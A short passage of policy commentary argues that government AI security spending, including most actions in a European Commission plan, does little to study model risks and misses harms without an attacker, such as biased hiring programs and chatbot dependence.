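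But some security work has little to do with how a model behaves. The European Commission distinguishes testing whether a model is useful for cyber defence from evaluating the risks it poses, and says the two need "different skills and resources". Of the six main actions in the first two parts of its plan, only the evaluation capacity is mainly for studying models' risks. The others deal with access to models, defensive use, guidance and repairing software. These are worth doing, but a government could finish all of them without learning anything more about whether a new model obeys its operators.

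Security work also misses harms that have no attacker, such as biased hiring programs, dependence on chatbots, and work lost to AI agents. A cyber agency would find no breach to repair in these cases. Governments that count all security spending as safety spending will overestimate how well they protect people from such harms.
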